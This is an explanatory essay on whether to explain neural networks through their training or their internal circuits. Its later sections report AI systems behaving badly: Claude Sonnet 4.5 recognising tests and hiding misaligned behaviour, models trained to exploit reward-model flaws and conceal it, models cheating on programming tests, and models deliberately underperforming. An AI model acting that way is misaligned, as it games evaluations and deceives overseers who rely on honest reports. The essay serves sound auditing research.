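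Saphra asks only that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints from training. She accepts that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, can be made without studying training history. She also says that watching a network train can't establish causes without experiments.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Lillicrap and Kording drew a stronger conclusion, that researchers should study how networks learn instead of looking for a description of what they have learned. Their main reason was that people can only understand compact descriptions. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), replies that this concerns how easily people can use a theory, not whether it is true. Ease of use depends on people's skills and tools, and changes over time. A preference for simple theories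 may even lead scientists away from the truth if the truth is complicated. Thompson adds that explanations concern particular phenomena, not whole systems. Someone who explains how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects doesn't need a compact description of everything else it does.

Biderman and colleagues argue for studying training on grounds other than compactness. They complain that developers usually patch a finished model without asking why it went wrong. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts and left the bias in the model. An account of training could explain where such a bias came from, and it would apply to every model that the same process produced.

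They would judge progress by what researchers can do. The easiest task is predicting a property before training ends. Redirecting a run that is going wrong is harder, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property is hardest. Researchers can already predict a language model's loss quite well, but without training a large model they can't yet say which passages of its training text it will memorise. Partly trained copies of the model give better forecasts than smaller models that have finished training.

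Training-level explanations have a mixed record as guides to designing models. If a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they actually work in it, matching that proportion in the training pictures isn't enough, and nobody knows a method that is. But Barez and colleagues report that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biological material out of a language model's pretraining data, and the model then resisted attempts to teach it this material, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. This is useful evidence of how changing the training data changes a model, and obtaining it required no knowledge of the model's circuits. The model could still look up the missing information if someone connected it to a search tool.

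Biderman and colleagues distinguish these abilities from understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why the prediction or recipe worked. They criticise most circuit research for describing a single model, often at a single checkpoint, but count studies of how circuits form among the most promising work towards the science they want.

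### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour. They expect a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. A third level, psychology, would study a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

Learning mechanics borrows its methods from physics. Its practitioners solve simplified networks exactly, study what happens as networks become infinitely wide or deep, and look for laws that relate a few measurable quantities. One practical success concerns the learning rate, the size $\eta$ of each training step. The best value for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale it with the network's width:

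$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

The theory gives the exponent $c$, so engineers can find $\eta_0$ on a small network and use it for a large one. Strictly speaking, the theory applies only to networks of infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

A theory of this kind explains little about the meaning of what a network learns. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory that describes widths, step sizes and average losses won't reveal that a classifier uses fingers as a cue.

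They expect learning mechanics and circuit research to help each other. Circuit researchers assume, for example, that features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity and that only a few are active at once. Learning mechanics might show when such assumptions hold. Circuit researchers in turn give theorists specific structures to explain, such as induction heads and the waves in networks that do modular addition. In both cases, researchers discovered the structure before theorists explained why training produces it. A theory of training that led researchers to an unsuspected circuit in a language model would be stronger evidence that the fields can help each other.

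### The case for studying one particular model

Chris Olah, who led much of the early research on circuits, compares circuit analysis to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, whose instructions are all present but hard for people to read. The comparison also suggests why knowing how a network was trained may not be enough to explain it, since someone can know a great deal about how a compiler works without knowing what a particular program does.

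A company deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position, because copies trained with different random seeds can behave differently even if the rest of the training recipe is the same. An outside auditor may not even know the recipe.

Researchers who study trained models disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Barez and colleagues report that Leo Gao defends an ambitious programme to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. Gao argues that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure or deception, which might lie in the part nobody has examined. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this goal, and wants researchers to start with loose measures of success and tighten them as methods improve.

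In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its own goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, presented the change in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said that progress toward the goal had been disappointing. It now chooses tasks that resemble the problems it expects from future models and tries the simplest methods first. The team still considers reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers.

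The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

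The example supports looking inside a particular model before releasing it, but it gives much less support to circuit explanations, because the researchers had a very incomplete idea of how the model recognised tests. The DeepMind team says its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and the team would presumably also use training data if that solved the problem faster. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wants interpretability researchers to do "model biology" on systems that behave in worrying ways and determine whether people should be concerned.

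### Searching for a hidden objective

If someone has trained an unwanted objective into a model, investigators could look for it in the training data, the internal activity or the model's answers. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such searches in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

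Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods including sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal it, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find it.

This shows that access to more than conversation with the model can be valuable, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. Only one team worked without them, and it may have been unlucky.

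In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which made 56 models.

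The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and made ten guesses each time, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. These were its overall success rates with some of the tools:

| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
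| A helper model gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Without a helper to supply varied prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat.

Methods such as making a model write the user's messages seem to work partly because they recover traces of the training data. One model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent looking for hidden behaviours rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it made the model write the user's messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14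 of 16 on another. The agent had inferred something about the training from the model's outputs and used it to predict the model's behaviour.

Tools that read internal activity helped in some cases. On one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 when it saw sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance. Other tools also raised its success on that model, including two that only use prompts. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

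The agent's success thus depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who knows how a model was trained therefore has some idea how far to trust a search that finds nothing.

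These results count against the claim that auditors must look inside a model to find hidden behaviours. They are weaker evidence about circuits, because the agent had features and steering but no traced circuits. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent never had the training data, so the benchmark can't compare reading the data with examining the network. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours taught by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

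Other audits suggest that more access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one in which teams limited to prompts failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Julian Minder and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training. An AI agent given this comparison identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

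Researchers can also use both kinds of explanation in one method. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied when a small Llama model refuses requests. They fitted a formula that predicts refusal from the model's internal features, then estimated how each of 200 training examples had changed the formula. The features describe how the model decides, and the examples help explain why it decides that way. Retraining without certain examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all of them, so the analysis also helped answer what would happen if the training data were different.

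### Where the conflict is real

Circuit tracing and repeated training runs compete for the same time and money. Access also limits what many researchers can study. Saphra says that companies rarely share checkpoints of their models, and that researchers can compare several training runs of a large model even less often. People outside the companies therefore study training mostly in small or fully open models, while anyone can look for circuits in a large model whose weights are public. Developers have the checkpoints and could do both, so the argument for shifting effort to training applies most strongly to them.

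Researchers also disagree about what counts as understanding. Sharkey and colleagues are satisfied if knowing a network's mechanisms allows people to predict or control it. Biderman and colleagues want to know why training produces the behaviour, and don't accept successful prediction as a substitute. They consider "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" the wrong level of description, because another training run might use a different neuron. They are probably right for a science of language models, but an engineer monitoring one particular model may need to know which neuron to watch.

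Some findings appear to contradict each other only because the experiments test different things. For example, researchers can disable a trained model's grammatical attention heads to test how that model works, or prevent the heads from forming during training to test what different training would produce. The results of these two experiments can differ without conflicting.

Training-level and circuit explanations conflict when they predict different behaviour for the same model on the same input. For example, a developer who knows that a classifier learned from thousands of photographs of tench and scored well on the standard test might expect it to recognise a photograph of one swimming in a pond. A researcher who has found that the classifier relies on the fingers holding the fish would expect it to fail. Testing the classifier on such a photograph could show which of them is right.

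Circuit explanations won't always be better than training-level ones. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of BERT in which neurons seemed to encode simple concepts only because the researchers had looked at a narrow set of sentences. They recommend testing a proposed mechanism on inputs unlike those used to find it, especially inputs where a shortcut would give a different answer.

For hidden objectives, such a test may not be available, and an auditor has to weigh the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that 1% of models trained in a certain way acquire a hidden objective, and that an examination of a model's internals gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the objective is there. If the examination finds one, the probability that it exists is

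$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8\%$$

If 30% of such models acquired one, the same finding would raise the probability to 79%. How much an auditor should conclude from the examination therefore depends on what they know about the training. The starting figure would matter less if the examination were much more reliable. If it wrongly reported an objective in only one in 10,000 models without one, and rarely missed a real one, a positive finding would be right about 99% of the time even when only 1% of models had one. Nobody knows how common such objectives are in today's largest models, or how often the examination would be wrong about them.
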